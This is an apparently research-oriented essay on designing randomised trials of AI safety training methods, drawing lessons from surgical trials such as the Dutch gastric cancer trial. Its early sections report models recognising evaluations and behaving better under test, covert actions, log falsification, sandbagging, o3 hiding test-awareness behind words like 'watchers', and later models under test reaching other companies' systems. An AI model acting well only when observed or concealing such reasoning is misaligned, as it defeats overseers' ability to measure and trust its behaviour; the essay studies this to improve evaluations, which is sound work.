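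This evaluation awareness only partly resembles a patient's guess about which arm of a trial they are in. It concerns whether there is a test at all, which the patient already knows. It can also change what the model does, whereas the patient's guess mainly affects what they report. A patient who feels better out of hope may go on feeling better after the trial, but there is no reason to expect a model that behaves well only under test to do so in ordinary use.

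If models recognise the test equally often in both arms, their awareness won't make a useless recipe look good. It may hide the benefit of a useful one, because a model that recognises the test could behave well with or without the recipe. The greater danger is a recipe that makes the model recognise the test more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and in 2% when it does. Suppose also that the recipe changes only how often the model recognises the test, and that the model never mistakes real use for a test.

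| Arm | Recognises the test | Misbehaviour in the test | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | 18.2% | 20% |
| Recipe | 70% | 7.4% | 20% |

The recipe seems to prevent more than half of the misbehaviour, and users get no benefit at all.

OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. Covert actions in its tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but OpenAI warns that the models' greater awareness of being tested may have confounded these results. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about the same work, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that some of the alignment training at least doubled this awareness. If awareness started at a few per cent, doubling it can't explain a thirtyfold fall, because the model would still be unaware in most cases. However,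 the researchers measured awareness by reading the chain of thought, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

A model's awareness of being tested can also rise when nobody is training for safety. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment environments. Over that training, the share of samples in which the model reasoned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. If a trial gives its recipe arm more reinforcement learning than its control arm, the extra training alone could make the recipe look safer. A sham with the same amount of training guards against this.

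OpenAI also tracked metagaming, its term for the broader habit of reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of that part of the training and o3's release. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to keep its thoughts about scoring out of the chain of thought. In another test, which gives the model a reason to sandbag, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%, so a model that thinks more about the test doesn't always behave better.

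A trial should at least measure awareness in both arms. Searching for the word "test" is not enough, because o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work, and OpenAI's staff needed extensive manual review to notice. Comparing the arms using only the samples in which the model seemed unaware can mislead, because the recipe may have changed which samples those are. If the recipe teaches the model to recognise the most tempting scenarios as tests, only the milder ones will remain in the recipe arm, and the recipe will again look effective.

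Changing the awareness itself is safer. Researchers can suppress it in both arms with a steering vector, using random vectors as a control, and check whether the recipe still has an advantage. They can also build the test from real conversations, because ordinary requests seldom seem to provoke metagaming. In samples of OpenAI's traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies and 0.01% of conversations with its coding tool Codex.

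Bang's index can also help compare the arms here. Researchers show each arm's model a mixture of real conversations and test scenarios, ask it to label each one, and calculate the index separately for the two kinds. A model that labels everything a test will score 1 on the tests and −1 on the real conversations, which means it can't tell them apart. If the recipe arm's model scores well on both and the control arm's model doesn't, the recipe has probably made the tests easier to recognise. Because the question itself mentions testing, the index may overstate how often the model recognises tests unprompted.

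## Reading the result: did the method fail or was it done badly?

Suppose the invented sycophancy recipe did no better than its sham in the trial. A critic concludes that hiding users' opinions from raters doesn't work. The recipe's author replies that the developers carried it out badly. Either could be right, and the data may not show which explanation is correct if the designers didn't prepare for this argument before the trial.

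### Twenty years of argument about one operation

Surgeons had a long dispute like this over the stomach cancer trial that Cook describes. Critics said the surgeons in the trial were still learning. When surgeons remove a stomach tumour, they also remove nearby lymph nodes, because the cancer may have spread there. A D1 operation removes the nodes right beside the stomach, and a D2 operation also removes nodes along the arteries that supply it.

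Surgeons expected a lot from D2. It was the routine operation in Japan, and *Quality control in the DGCT* (Bonenkamp, 1998) reports that Japanese surgeons thought it would be unethical to randomise patients to anything less. *Sample size calculation for clinical trials* (Fayers, 2000) reports that 26 experienced surgeons, asked in 1986, predicted on average that D2 would raise five-year survival by 9.4 percentage points.

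A British trial of 400 patients then found no benefit. In *Patient survival after D1 and D2 resections for gastric cancer* (1999), the risk of dying from stomach cancer was about the same in both arms (hazard ratio 1.05, interval 0.79 to 1.39). Fayers reports that 6.5% of D1 patients and 13% of D2 patients died soon after surgery.

The organisers of a larger Dutch trial tried hard to make sure the surgeons were skilled. A Japanese expert taught the operation and attended about 50 cases, and the surgeons also got a booklet and a video. Hartgrink, van de Velde and colleagues report in *Extended Lymph Node Dissection for Gastric Cancer* (2004) that local surgeons did the D1 operations under supervision, while nine specially trained surgeons travelled to the patients' hospitals to do the D2 operations. Even so, 10% of the D2 patients died in hospital or within 30 days, compared with 4% of the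 D1 patients.

The trial followed 711 patients whose cancer looked curable. The five-year figures below come from *Evolution in the surgical management of gastric cancer*, and the last row comes from *Surgical treatment of gastric cancer* (Songun, Putter and colleagues, 2010).

| Years of follow-up | Alive after D1 | Alive after D2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 47% |
| 11 | 30% | 35% |
| 15 | 21% | 29% |

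None of these differences is statistically significant. After 11 years, Hartgrink and colleagues concluded that D2 had no overall long-term benefit. After 15 years, Songun and colleagues, several of whom had co-written the earlier paper, recommended D2 for curable stomach cancer. By then 48% of the D1 patients had died of stomach cancer, compared with 37% of the D2 patients, a significant difference. A little of this difference is misleading, because a patient who dies from the operation can't die of cancer later. The D2 operation killed about 6 more patients in every 100 than D1 did, and perhaps half of them would otherwise have died of cancer, which would account for about 3 of the 11 percentage points.

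Some evidence suggests that the operation was done badly in the 1990s. In Bonenkamp's figures, each trained surgeon other than the Japanese expert was responsible for between 23 and 61 of the D2 patients, with an average of 37. In a separate series, *Prospective comparison of D1 vs modified D2 gastrectomy for carcinoma*, five of the first 40 D2 patients died after surgery but only one of the last 42. If that is typical, many of the Dutch surgeons spent the whole trial learning. But the difference in that series could be due to chance (P = 0.079), and results can improve for reasons other than the surgeon's skill. In *D2 gastrectomy*, Parikh, Johnson and colleagues followed one surgeon's first 38 cases and saw complications become less frequent, but the patients in the third year were also healthier.

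*Optimal extent of lymph node dissection in gastric cancer* attributes the British and Dutch results to inexperienced surgeons, hospitals with few cases, and frequent removal of the spleen and pancreas. It contrasts their death rates with 0.8% in a Japanese trial. But the patients' age also matters. In the Dutch D2 arm, 5.9% of patients under 70 died in hospital, compared with 17% of older patients.

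Removing the spleen and the tail of the pancreas is a separate problem from inexperience. The D2 protocol in the Dutch trial required it for tumours in the upper stomach, because some of the nodes lie near those organs. Surgeons removed the spleen in 37% of D2 patients and 11% of D1 patients, and the tail of the pancreas in 30% and 3%. Patients who lost their spleen were more than twice as likely to die in hospital, although they may also have had worse tumours. A surgeon who followed the protocol perfectly would still have exposed patients with upper-stomach tumours to the extra risk.

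The D2 operation that Songun and colleagues recommend leaves the spleen in place. D2's supporters were right that a better version was possible, but part of the improvement came from changing the method. The trials' findings about the original version, done by surgeons with that much experience, still hold. An AI developer who fixes a failed recipe by removing a harmful step should also call the result a new recipe and test it again.

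### The same argument about AI safety papers

AI safety researchers now disagree in much the same way about published results. Some who tried to repeat well-received experiments say they couldn't, or that a result appeared only under one narrow way of running the evaluation. Others reply that many sound methods are fiddly, so a replicator who lacks know-how the paper left out, or whose code has a small bug, will fail to reproduce a real effect. They worry that people will mistake papers reporting such effects for misleading ones.

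How much unwritten know-how is acceptable depends on what the paper claims. If researchers report only that they once got a certain result with a certain model, it doesn't matter if nobody else has their skill. But if they claim that developers can use the method to make models safer, other developers have to be able to carry it out. A method that works only with undocumented settings doesn't support that claim, even if the experiment was honest. Every method requires some know-how, but people who claim to have it should be able to teach it to others.

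*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would replicate such papers, proposes a sensible procedure. The team would write its own code from the paper's description, because rerunning the original code would also reproduce any undocumented choices. If the result didn't appear, the team would ask the original researchers for help. If it still didn't appear, the team would publish what it had tried and admit that the implications were unclear. According to the plan, a "replication is just as dubious as the paper itself", and most replications will probably find at most minor problems.

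A more formal version of this could add help in stages and record when the effect appears:

1. The replicating team works from the written recipe alone. If it succeeds, the instructions are sufficient.
2. The author answers the team's questions in writing. If this makes the difference, the answers belong in the recipe.
3. The author works alongside the team. If only this succeeds, the author's training is part of the recipe.

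If a competent team fails even with the author's help, it is hard to blame a lack of know-how. This procedure depends on access to the original materials. The original sleeper-agent models, for instance, were never released, which makes it harder for outsiders to explain why later experiments with Llama gave mixed results.

### What to settle before anyone sees the results

The designers should first agree on a fidelity threshold and on what follows if it isn't met. For the invented recipe, they could specify in the protocol that if fewer than five of the six developers meet the minimum standard, a null result will count as evidence that developers struggle to carry out the recipe, but not as evidence against hiding opinions. Developers who miss the standard stay in the main analysis.

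Bonenkamp's paper shows how hard a fidelity score can be to interpret afterwards. He counted the groups of nodes that a surgeon should have removed but from which the pathologist reported none. Three or more groups were missing in 26% of D2 patients, compared with 15% of D1 patients. But some small groups contain no nodes, and pathologists miss nodes. When the Japanese expert picked the nodes out of the tissue himself, 43% of those patients had at least one group missing, compared with 78% of his other patients. He did this for only seven patients, but the score evidently measured the laboratory's work as well as the surgeon's. A developer could also fail an audit because of the auditor's mistakes, which is another reason to test the audit before setting the trial's threshold.

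The second precaution is a positive control, a task with a known result that a competent team should be able to reproduce. Each developer could apply an established recipe, using the same staff, raters and computers as for the new one. If a team can't make the established recipe work, its failure with the new one is only weak evidence against the new recipe. The control has to require skills similar to those the new recipe requires, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. For example, surgeons' skill ratings for one weight-loss operation didn't predict their complications in another.

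A positive control also needs enough runs. Suppose a competent team using the established recipe gets a fall of 15 points on average, results vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the pass mark is a fall of 7.5 points. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 12 × √(2/3), or 9.8 points. A competent team would then fail by chance 22% of the time, and a team whose version had no effect would pass just as often. With ten runs per arm, both error rates fall to 8%.

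A different positive control checks the evaluation. The recipe's author supplies a model they have already trained successfully, and the evaluator scores it among the others without knowing which it is. If this model doesn't score better than an untreated one, either the test questions can't detect the improvement or the author's original result was wrong, and neither is the developers' fault.

The Dutch trial had no such check on the surgeons, because different people did the two operations. If the nine trained surgeons had also done some D1 operations, a high death rate in those operations would have suggested a problem with the surgeons or their patients, and a low one would have suggested that the problem was the difficulty of D2.

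The third precaution is to measure skill before any outcomes are known. Outside experts could rate a practice run without knowing whose it was, as surgeons rated one another's videos, or the organiser could count the staff's earlier runs. The author should then predict a result, such as a fall of at least 10 points at the developers in the top half of the ratings. If the recipe doesn't achieve it, the author can't easily blame a lack of skill. The ROLARR trial recorded surgeons' experience as it went along, so its analysts could examine a similar defence of robotic surgery, that the surgeons lacked experience.

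### Why results can't be the measure of skill

Without an independent measure of skill, people tend to infer it from the outcome. They reason that Developer F got a bad result, so F must have done the work badly, and the result therefore doesn't count against the recipe. But if "skilled" means "got a good result", the claim that the recipe works for skilled developers is true by definition, and no trial could contradict it.

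The same reasoning can make a worthless recipe look good. Suppose the recipe does nothing, and luck alone gives the six developers' results a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best three of the six will show a fall of about 7 points. An author who counts only those three as competent will mistake this fall for an effect of the recipe, but it will disappear when the three developers repeat the work.

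Some of the argument about D2 has this flaw. It treats the high death rate after surgery as proof that the surgeons were unskilled, but that death rate was part of what needed explaining. The number of D2 operations each surgeon had done is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the patients fared. Similarly, Baines and colleagues' caveat that leading companies may have better versions of midtraining can be tested only if somebody names those companies before seeing their results.

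### Combining fidelity with effect

Once a threshold is set, a trial's result falls into one of four cells. "No effect" here means the confidence interval rules out any benefit large enough to be worth having.

| | Effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | The recipe works for developers like these. Whether it works for the reason its author gives depends on the sham. | The recipe doesn't work on these models. If the teams passed the positive control, "done badly" is a weak defence. |
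| Low fidelity | Something helped, but perhaps not the part the author considers essential. Proper implementation might do better. | The trial says little about the idea behind the recipe. It does show that these developers, given this much support, got no benefit. |

People are most likely to misread the two low-fidelity cells. If a developer got the full benefit while a fifth of the comparisons still revealed the user's opinion, hiding opinions may not be what helps. A more careful version may then work no better than the sloppy one, though the method's supporters will tend to assume it would.

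When a badly implemented version of a method fails, the person who proposed the method will want to disregard the result, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to develop the idea further. But a regulator has to take it into account, because requiring a method that ordinary developers can't carry out well won't protect users.

Many trials are too imprecise to place in any of the four cells. For example, a null result from the crossed trial with six developers and 120 runs would have supported neither the critic nor the author. The trial's standard error was 4.6 points, so the interval around an average effect of zero would have run from about −12 to 12, and the recipe could still improve results by about 12 points.

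### Adjusting for developers who didn't carry it out

Suppose a trial randomly assigns some developers to the recipe and others to a control. Those assigned to the recipe improve by 9 points more on average, but only 60% of them carry it out. The 9 points are the effect of being assigned the recipe, which is what a regulator needs to know. A developer who intends to carry out the recipe wants to know the effect of doing so.

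The 9 points are an average over both groups of developers:

9 = 0.6 × E + 0.4 × R

E is the effect among those who carried out the recipe, and R is the effect of being assigned to it among those who didn't. If R is zero, E is 9 / 0.6 = 15 points.

R isn't zero if assignment changed anything else. Some developers might have hired better raters for the recipe, then abandoned it but kept the raters. If that improved the models of the 40% by 3 points, E is (9 − 1.2) / 0.6 = 13. If the abandoned attempts made their models 3 points worse, E is 17. Developers who carried out half the recipe cause the same problem, because half the recipe probably has some effect.

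A strict fidelity threshold makes this error worse. If the analyst raises the threshold until only 45% of the developers meet it, the formula gives 9 / 0.45 = 20 points, even though the recipe and the results are the same. Developers who fell just short still got most of the benefit, but their improvement is counted as if it came from those who met the threshold. For this calculation, the threshold should separate developers who did none of the recipe from those who did some of it, so it may be much lower than the one used to judge fidelity.

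Developers in the control arm may also use the recipe, especially if it is public. The analyst then estimates the effect of using it by dividing the effect of assignment by the difference between the two arms in the share who used it. Cook gives an extreme case from a trial of surgery for slipped discs. Only 60% of the patients assigned to surgery had it, but so did 45% of those assigned to other care. Dividing by this difference of 15 percentage points multiplies the effect of assignment by almost 7. Suppose, for illustration, that assignment to surgery improved a pain score by 3 points, with an interval from −1 to 7. The estimated effect of having surgery would be 20 points, with an interval from about −7 to 47.

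Dividing by 0.6 scales the estimate and its interval together, so the adjustment can't turn a null result into a positive one. The adjusted effect of 15 points applies only to developers who carry out the recipe when assigned to it. The other 40% might get a larger or smaller effect if they carried it out properly.

Simply comparing the developers who carried out the recipe with those who didn't would probably overstate its effect, because developers who manage to carry it out are likely to have better staff, who improve a model in other ways too. Suppose the models of the 60% who can carry out the recipe would have improved by 8 points without it, and those of the other 40% not at all. The figures below are average improvements, in points.

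| | Control arm | Recipe arm |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who would carry out the recipe | 8 | 23 |
| Developers who wouldn't | 0 | 0 |
| All developers | 4.8 | 13.8 |

The two groups within the recipe arm differ by 23 points, but 8 of those points come from better staff, and the true effect is 15. Comparing the developers who carried out the recipe with the whole control arm gives 23 − 4.8 = 18.2, which is also too high. Only the comparison between the full arms is fair. They differ by 13.8 − 4.8 = 9 points, and dividing that by 0.6, the share of developers who carried out the recipe, gives the correct 15.

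In the Dutch trial, for example, Bonenkamp found no link between adherence to the protocol and survival. But in *Quality control of lymph node dissection in the Dutch Gastric Cancer Trial*, de Steur, Hartgrink and colleagues (2015) concluded from the 15-year results that poor adherence may have hidden a real benefit of D2. Van de Velde was an author of both papers. Leaving out patients with major departures from the protocol raised survival from 29.0% to 32.6% in the D2 arm and from 21.2% to 23.2% in the D1 arm, so the difference between the arms hardly changed and was still not significant.

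In both arms, patients with three or more groups of nodes missing had much lower survival than the rest (10% against 23% after D1, and 17% against 33% after D2). Poor surgery could explain this, but so could some difference between the patients, since the trial didn't randomise them to good or bad adherence. De Steur and colleagues did find a significant survival advantage for D2, 35.7% against 19.9%, when they compared selected groups of 139 D2 patients and 282 D1 patients. But they had made several such comparisons, so this result is a reason to run another trial and doesn't make the first one a success.

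Excluding cases after randomisation causes a similar problem. The Dutch organisers ruled 30 patients ineligible because the trained surgeon couldn't attend their D2 operations. No equivalent exclusion was possible in the D1 arm. Cook advises analysing everyone in the arm they were assigned to, adding an analysis that allows for compliance where useful, and specifying the reasons for any exclusion before the trial starts. If an AI trial excluded developers who couldn't find suitable raters, it would lose developers only from the recipe arm, and probably the weaker ones.

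### Reporting the spread

A mean usually comes with a confidence interval, which readers easily mistake for the range of results developers can expect. For the original six developers, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 2 to 22 points. The range given earlier for a seventh developer, −15 to 39, is much wider and is called a prediction interval.

That calculation treated each developer's result as exact. In a trial with repeated runs, the analyst first has to subtract the luck, as in the pilot. With ten runs per arm and a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, luck adds 2 × 144 / 10 = 28.8 to the variance of each developer's measured effect. The prediction interval for a new developer's true effect is then

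mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between developers, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of developers (2.57 for six). The table assumes a mean of 12 and a τ of 10, as in the earlier comparison of crossed designs.

| Developers | Runs per arm at each | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval for a new developer |
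|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0 to 24 | −16 to 40 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 to 20 | −11 to 35 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 to 14 | −8 to 32 |

With a hundred developers, researchers would know the mean almost exactly, but a new developer still couldn't be sure of any benefit. More data can't narrow the prediction interval much further, because the developers differ, but knowing something about the new developer can. If the skill ratings taken before the trial explained half of the variance between developers, the last interval would shrink to about −2 to 26 for a developer of average skill.

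A report should also estimate how many developers would be worse off. If true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 10, the recipe would harm the models of about one developer in nine. Six results are too few to confirm that shape, so the report should list each developer's effect for readers to judge. All these predictions also assume that the new developer resembles those in the trial, which is doubtful if only enthusiasts volunteered.

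### What to report

The CONSORT guideline has an extension for nonpharmacologic (non-drug) treatments. Its items deal largely with the people who deliver the treatment, so they suit a training recipe well. The second column adapts them to AI.

| The extension's requirement | In a trial of a training recipe |
|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria for centres and care providers | Which developers could join, and what experience their staff needed |
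| Components of both treatments, with any standardising or tailoring | The full recipe and the full control, including what developers could change |
| How the researchers checked or improved adherence | The audit, the threshold, and any help from the recipe's author |
| How they allocated care providers to arms | Whether each developer ran one arm or both, and who decided |
| How they allowed for clustering by provider | The intraclass correlation used for planning and the one found |
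| Number of providers in each arm, and patients treated by each | Number of developers in each arm, and every run by each, including abandoned ones |
| Providers' experience and qualifications | Earlier runs, skill ratings and positive-control results |
| Who was blinded, and how the researchers limited bias otherwise | What the engineers, graders and statistician knew, and when |
| Both treatments as actually delivered | Audit results, changes along the way, and the tuning budget spent on each arm |
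| Interpretation in light of the comparator, the blinding and any unequal expertise | Which developers the result applies to, and which arm had the more practised teams |

An AI trial should also report the estimand, each developer's own effect and the prediction interval. If it adjusts for incomplete implementation, it should give the unadjusted effect first and explain why assignment alone would not have changed the results of developers who didn't carry out the recipe.

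Cook warns that a surgical trial which doesn't report its surgeons' expertise invites criticism. Reporting it lets readers judge whether the criticism is fair, though critics may still object. Bonenkamp published the number of D2 patients for each supervising surgeon, so anyone who suspects those surgeons were still learning can check how much practice the trial gave them.

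## What does not carry over from drug trials, and what to do with few developers

Several groups of researchers want AI evaluation to adopt much more of medicine's approach to trials. They mostly mean trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model. A trial of a training recipe may have to randomise developers instead, and some of the borrowed methods then stop working.

### The case for clinical standards

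*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI changes what people can do. Governments and companies use such trials to decide which models are safe to release, but the trials differ so much in their definitions, outcomes and methods that nobody can combine the results. As a warning about loose standards, the paper cites the social and behavioural sciences, where only about half of published claims held up when researchers tested them on new data. Its recommendations include registering the protocol in advance, naming a single main outcome, fixing the version of the model, and requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05.

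Others would adopt medicine's reporting rules almost unchanged, using CONSORT for trial results and SPIRIT for trial protocols. Medical researchers spent decades refining these rules, and AI safety has no agreed rules of its own for such trials.

People who have run the trials are more cautious. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them, whose studies had a median of 110 participants. The interviewees described models that changed partway through a study, control groups that used AI anyway, and participants who knew which group they were in. Paskov and colleagues still want randomised trials, but think policy should rest on several studies of different designs. Also, nobody has tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves research, as the paper that proposes them acknowledges.

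Most of this advice takes little effort to follow and applies equally well to a trial of the invented sycophancy recipe. However, someone who drops out of a trial of 110 people is easy to replace and has no say over the results, whereas there are very few developers, and each one builds the intervention and owns the model and logs that the researchers need. Readers may also be able to tell which company did badly, so a developer has a commercial reason to refuse to take part, to withdraw, or to limit what the researchers publish.

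### Only a handful of developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If all six joined a nested trial, three could use the recipe and three a control.

The simplest way to test the result is to calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six developers get the recipe. Even if all three with the recipe beat all three without it, the actual assignment and the one with the arms swapped would give equally large differences, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20.

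| Developers, half in each arm | Possible assignments | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 924 | 0.002 |

With six developers, the test can't reach significance at the 5% level, however well the recipe works. The stricter 0.5% level requires twelve. Other tests can give lower p-values, but only by assuming that developers' results follow a bell curve, and six developers are too few to check that.

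A crossed trial does better. With the earlier standard error of 4.6 points, six developers would need an average effect of about 12 points to reach the 5% level. To reach the 0.5% level, they would need about 22 points, nearly as much as the best of the original six developers achieved.

A regulator whose rule covers only these six companies can use the smaller standard error of 2.2 points. But the rule also has to work on next year's models, with whatever staff the companies have then, and a trial can't sample either.

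### Developers who copy each other

These calculations assume that each developer's result is independent of the others. In reality, the companies hire each other's engineers and read the same papers, and some train on text that the same models wrote. If the true effects at any two of J developers have a correlation of r, the J developers are worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

independent ones. For six developers and a correlation of 0.3, which is an invented figure, this comes to 2.4.

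The trial can't measure this correlation, because whatever the developers share shifts all their results together and leaves the spread between them unchanged. Suppose all six hire the same unusually careful rating firm. The recipe works for all six, and their close agreement looks like strong evidence, but the recipe does nothing for a seventh developer with an ordinary rating firm. The trial's report should therefore list any suppliers, starting models and former colleagues the developers share, and the organisers should try to recruit at least one developer with few such connections.

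Developers can also copy each other during the trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that control patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas people in an AI study can easily cheat. Developers in a control group could just as easily get a published training recipe.

The interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules. All three could work with developers. The recipe's author could also delay publication until the last run ends, but that would keep a possibly useful safety method from everyone else until then.

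### A method and a model that keep changing

While planning a three-month study, one interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests. The company had updated the model without changing its name, and the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues explain that the comparison stays fair if an update reaches both arms at once, although the study then measures the effect of a changing system. An update that reaches some participants before others can bias the comparison.

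Developers can avoid this problem more easily than outside researchers because they can store a copy of the starting model and use it for every run. But the result then applies to the stored model, which may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

Evidence about surgery goes out of date too. In *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time*, Ukai, Shikata and colleagues (2016) combined trials comparing keyhole with open appendix removal, adding them in order of publication. In the trials up to 2001, the odds of an abdominal abscess were 2.35 times as high after keyhole surgery (interval 1.30 to 4.25). With trials up to 2012 included, the ratio fell to 1.32 (0.84 to 2.10) and was no longer significant. A rough calculation from these two figures suggests that the later trials alone would give a ratio of about 0.56 (0.3 to 1.2), so keyhole surgery may even have become safer.

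Better instruments and more practised surgeons could explain the change. But the early result may also have been due to chance, because abscesses were rare (104 among 6,512 patients) and Ukai and colleagues found no significant difference at any point when they corrected for testing the data repeatedly. By contrast, keyhole surgery's advantage in wound infections became significant in 1995 and remained so.

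An AI developer could keep a similar running total by repeating a small comparison of the recipe and the control on each new model. If the effect shrinks from one model to the next, the developer will find out before the effect disappears.

### Disasters too rare to count

Suppose a model does something disastrous in one of every 100,000 tasks, and a recipe halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level, a trial needs about

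7.84 × (0.00001 + 0.000005) / (0.00001 − 0.000005)² ≈ 4.7 million

tasks in each arm. Automated tests could reach that number, but each task would have to give the model a realistic opportunity to cause a disaster.

Real incidents are too rare to test a safeguard by counting them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes cases from 2026 in which models under test reached other companies' systems: one at OpenAI, three that Anthropic disclosed, and one at Meta. If three companies had adopted a new safeguard that year and three hadn't, totals this small would have shown almost nothing about whether it worked.

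Researchers therefore count something more common, such as small deceptions in a test, and assume that a recipe that reduces those will also reduce the disasters. This may be wrong, because training could remove the clumsy deceptions that graders notice and leave the careful ones. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study made the related point that finding no danger along one route to misuse doesn't rule out danger along others.

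Another option is to pay skilled attackers to try to provoke the disastrous behaviour in models from both arms, with equal time on each. If they succeed within two days on the control models but still haven't succeeded after twenty days on the models trained with the recipe, the recipe has made the behaviour harder to provoke. This doesn't measure how often the behaviour would happen in ordinary use.

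### A control that costs as much as the model

In principle, a developer could train its largest model twice, once with the recipe and once without. Few companies would pay for a second full training run just as a control, let alone the ten runs per arm in the earlier examples.

If the recipe comes late in training, the developer doesn't have to train every model from scratch. Suppose the recipe occupies the last 2% of a run. The developer trains one model to the 98% point, makes 20 copies, and finishes ten with the recipe and ten with the control. This takes 98% + 20 × 2%, or 138% of the compute for one full run, compared with 2,000% for 20 separate runs. All 20 copies share any luck from the first 98%, so the result applies only to that starting model.

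This doesn't help with an intervention that begins on the first day of training, such as filtering dangerous documents out of the training data. The only affordable control for such an intervention is a smaller model.

### Success that did not travel

A good result may depend on where the trial took place. Surgical teams read the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. In the first study, published in 2009, deaths and complications fell substantially after a small group of hospitals in rich and poor countries introduced the checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Almost all reported using it nearly every time, but a 2014 study found no significant fall in deaths or complications across the province.

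One explanation is that the checklist works only when people carry it out properly. The first hospitals had volunteered and had local leaders who trained the staff, while a team in Ontario could tick the boxes without having the conversation the checklist calls for. The first study may also have overstated the benefit, because it compared each hospital's results before and after the checklist and had no control hospitals. Any other improvement during that time would have looked like an effect of the checklist. Ontario's hospitals may also already have been so safe that the checklist could prevent little further harm.

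A regulator would respond differently to each explanation. If teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks, the remedy is training and inspection. If the first study overestimated the benefit, better training won't help much. If Ontario had little preventable harm left, the checklist belongs in hospitals with worse results.

The experiment by Bold and colleagues in Kenya rules out some of these alternatives. It gave some schools an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract, kept others as a control group, and randomised whether an international charity or the government ran the programme. Pupils' test scores rose where the charity ran it but not where the government did. Because schools were assigned at random, a better choice of schools can't explain the difference.

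Bold and colleagues found that differences between the teachers themselves explained little of the gap between the charity's results and the government's. The government carried out the programme more slowly, and the contracts faced political opposition, including from the teachers' union. Teachers working for the government may therefore have expected permanent jobs whatever their results, although their contracts had the same wording as the charity's. The gap may also have arisen because this charity was unusually capable. The experiment can't rule that out, because it included many schools but only one charity and one government.

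A training recipe could work well when its author tests it at two enthusiastic companies, but less well once a regulator makes it compulsory and other companies assign it to whoever is free. A trial meant to inform such a rule should include some developers who didn't volunteer.

### Building up evidence in stages

Surgeons evaluate new operations with a framework called IDEAL, after its five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Each stage requires the kind of evidence that is realistic at that point. The last column shows the framework adapted to a training recipe.

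| Stage | In surgery | For a training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | One surgeon tries the operation on a few patients | The author applies the recipe to one model and reports every attempt |
| Development | A few surgeons refine it and record each change | One or two other teams help to revise it, and every version gets a number |
| Exploration | More surgeons take part, and researchers study how they learn | Several developers repeat the recipe in a pilot, and the author fixes the fidelity limits |
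| Assessment | A randomised trial | A crossed or staggered trial |
| Long-term study | A register of patients | Audits and small repeat comparisons on each new model |

The first three stages can show that people other than the author can carry out the recipe and that it has stopped changing. Checking this first avoids an expensive trial of a version the author is about to replace. These stages usually can't show that the recipe is better than the alternative, because that requires a fair comparison. A company may also adopt the recipe after the second stage and lose interest in the fourth.

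### Staggered introduction

In a staggered trial, every developer eventually uses the recipe, but each starts at a randomly assigned time. This suits a regulator who has already decided to introduce a rule, and developers who would refuse to go without the recipe permanently.

Suppose six developers start one month apart. They can start in 720 orders, so the lowest possible p-value is about 2/720, or 0.003, compared with 0.10 in an ordinary nested trial with six developers. The trial will produce a p-value near 0.003 only if the effect is large and consistent.

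Analysts have to compare developers within the same month. Suppose everyone's models are improving, and by the fourth month the failure rate has fallen by 15 points at developers who have started using the recipe and by 6 points at those still waiting. The recipe's effect is then about 9 points. A before-and-after comparison, like the one in the first checklist study, would give 15 points.

Developers waiting to start using the recipe can learn from those who have already started, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Developers who have used the recipe for five months will also be better at it than those in their first month. With six companies, it is hard to estimate how much to correct for learning.

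One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using staggered releases. Companies often release a product to some users before others because they can't supply everyone at once. If the order depends on capacity or geography, the early and late users are roughly comparable, and researchers get something close to a trial for very little money. The same could work for a classifier that blocks dangerous answers, unless the company applies it to its riskiest customers first. But a roll-out within one company has only one implementer, no matter how many users it reaches.

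### Several teams on smaller models

There may be fewer than twelve frontier developers, so the twelve-developer crossed design described earlier could instead use university groups and small companies. At least twelve of these can certainly retrain an open-weight model. Each team could apply the same written recipe and the same control to the same small model, with five runs per arm. This would show both the average effect and how much it depends on who does the work.

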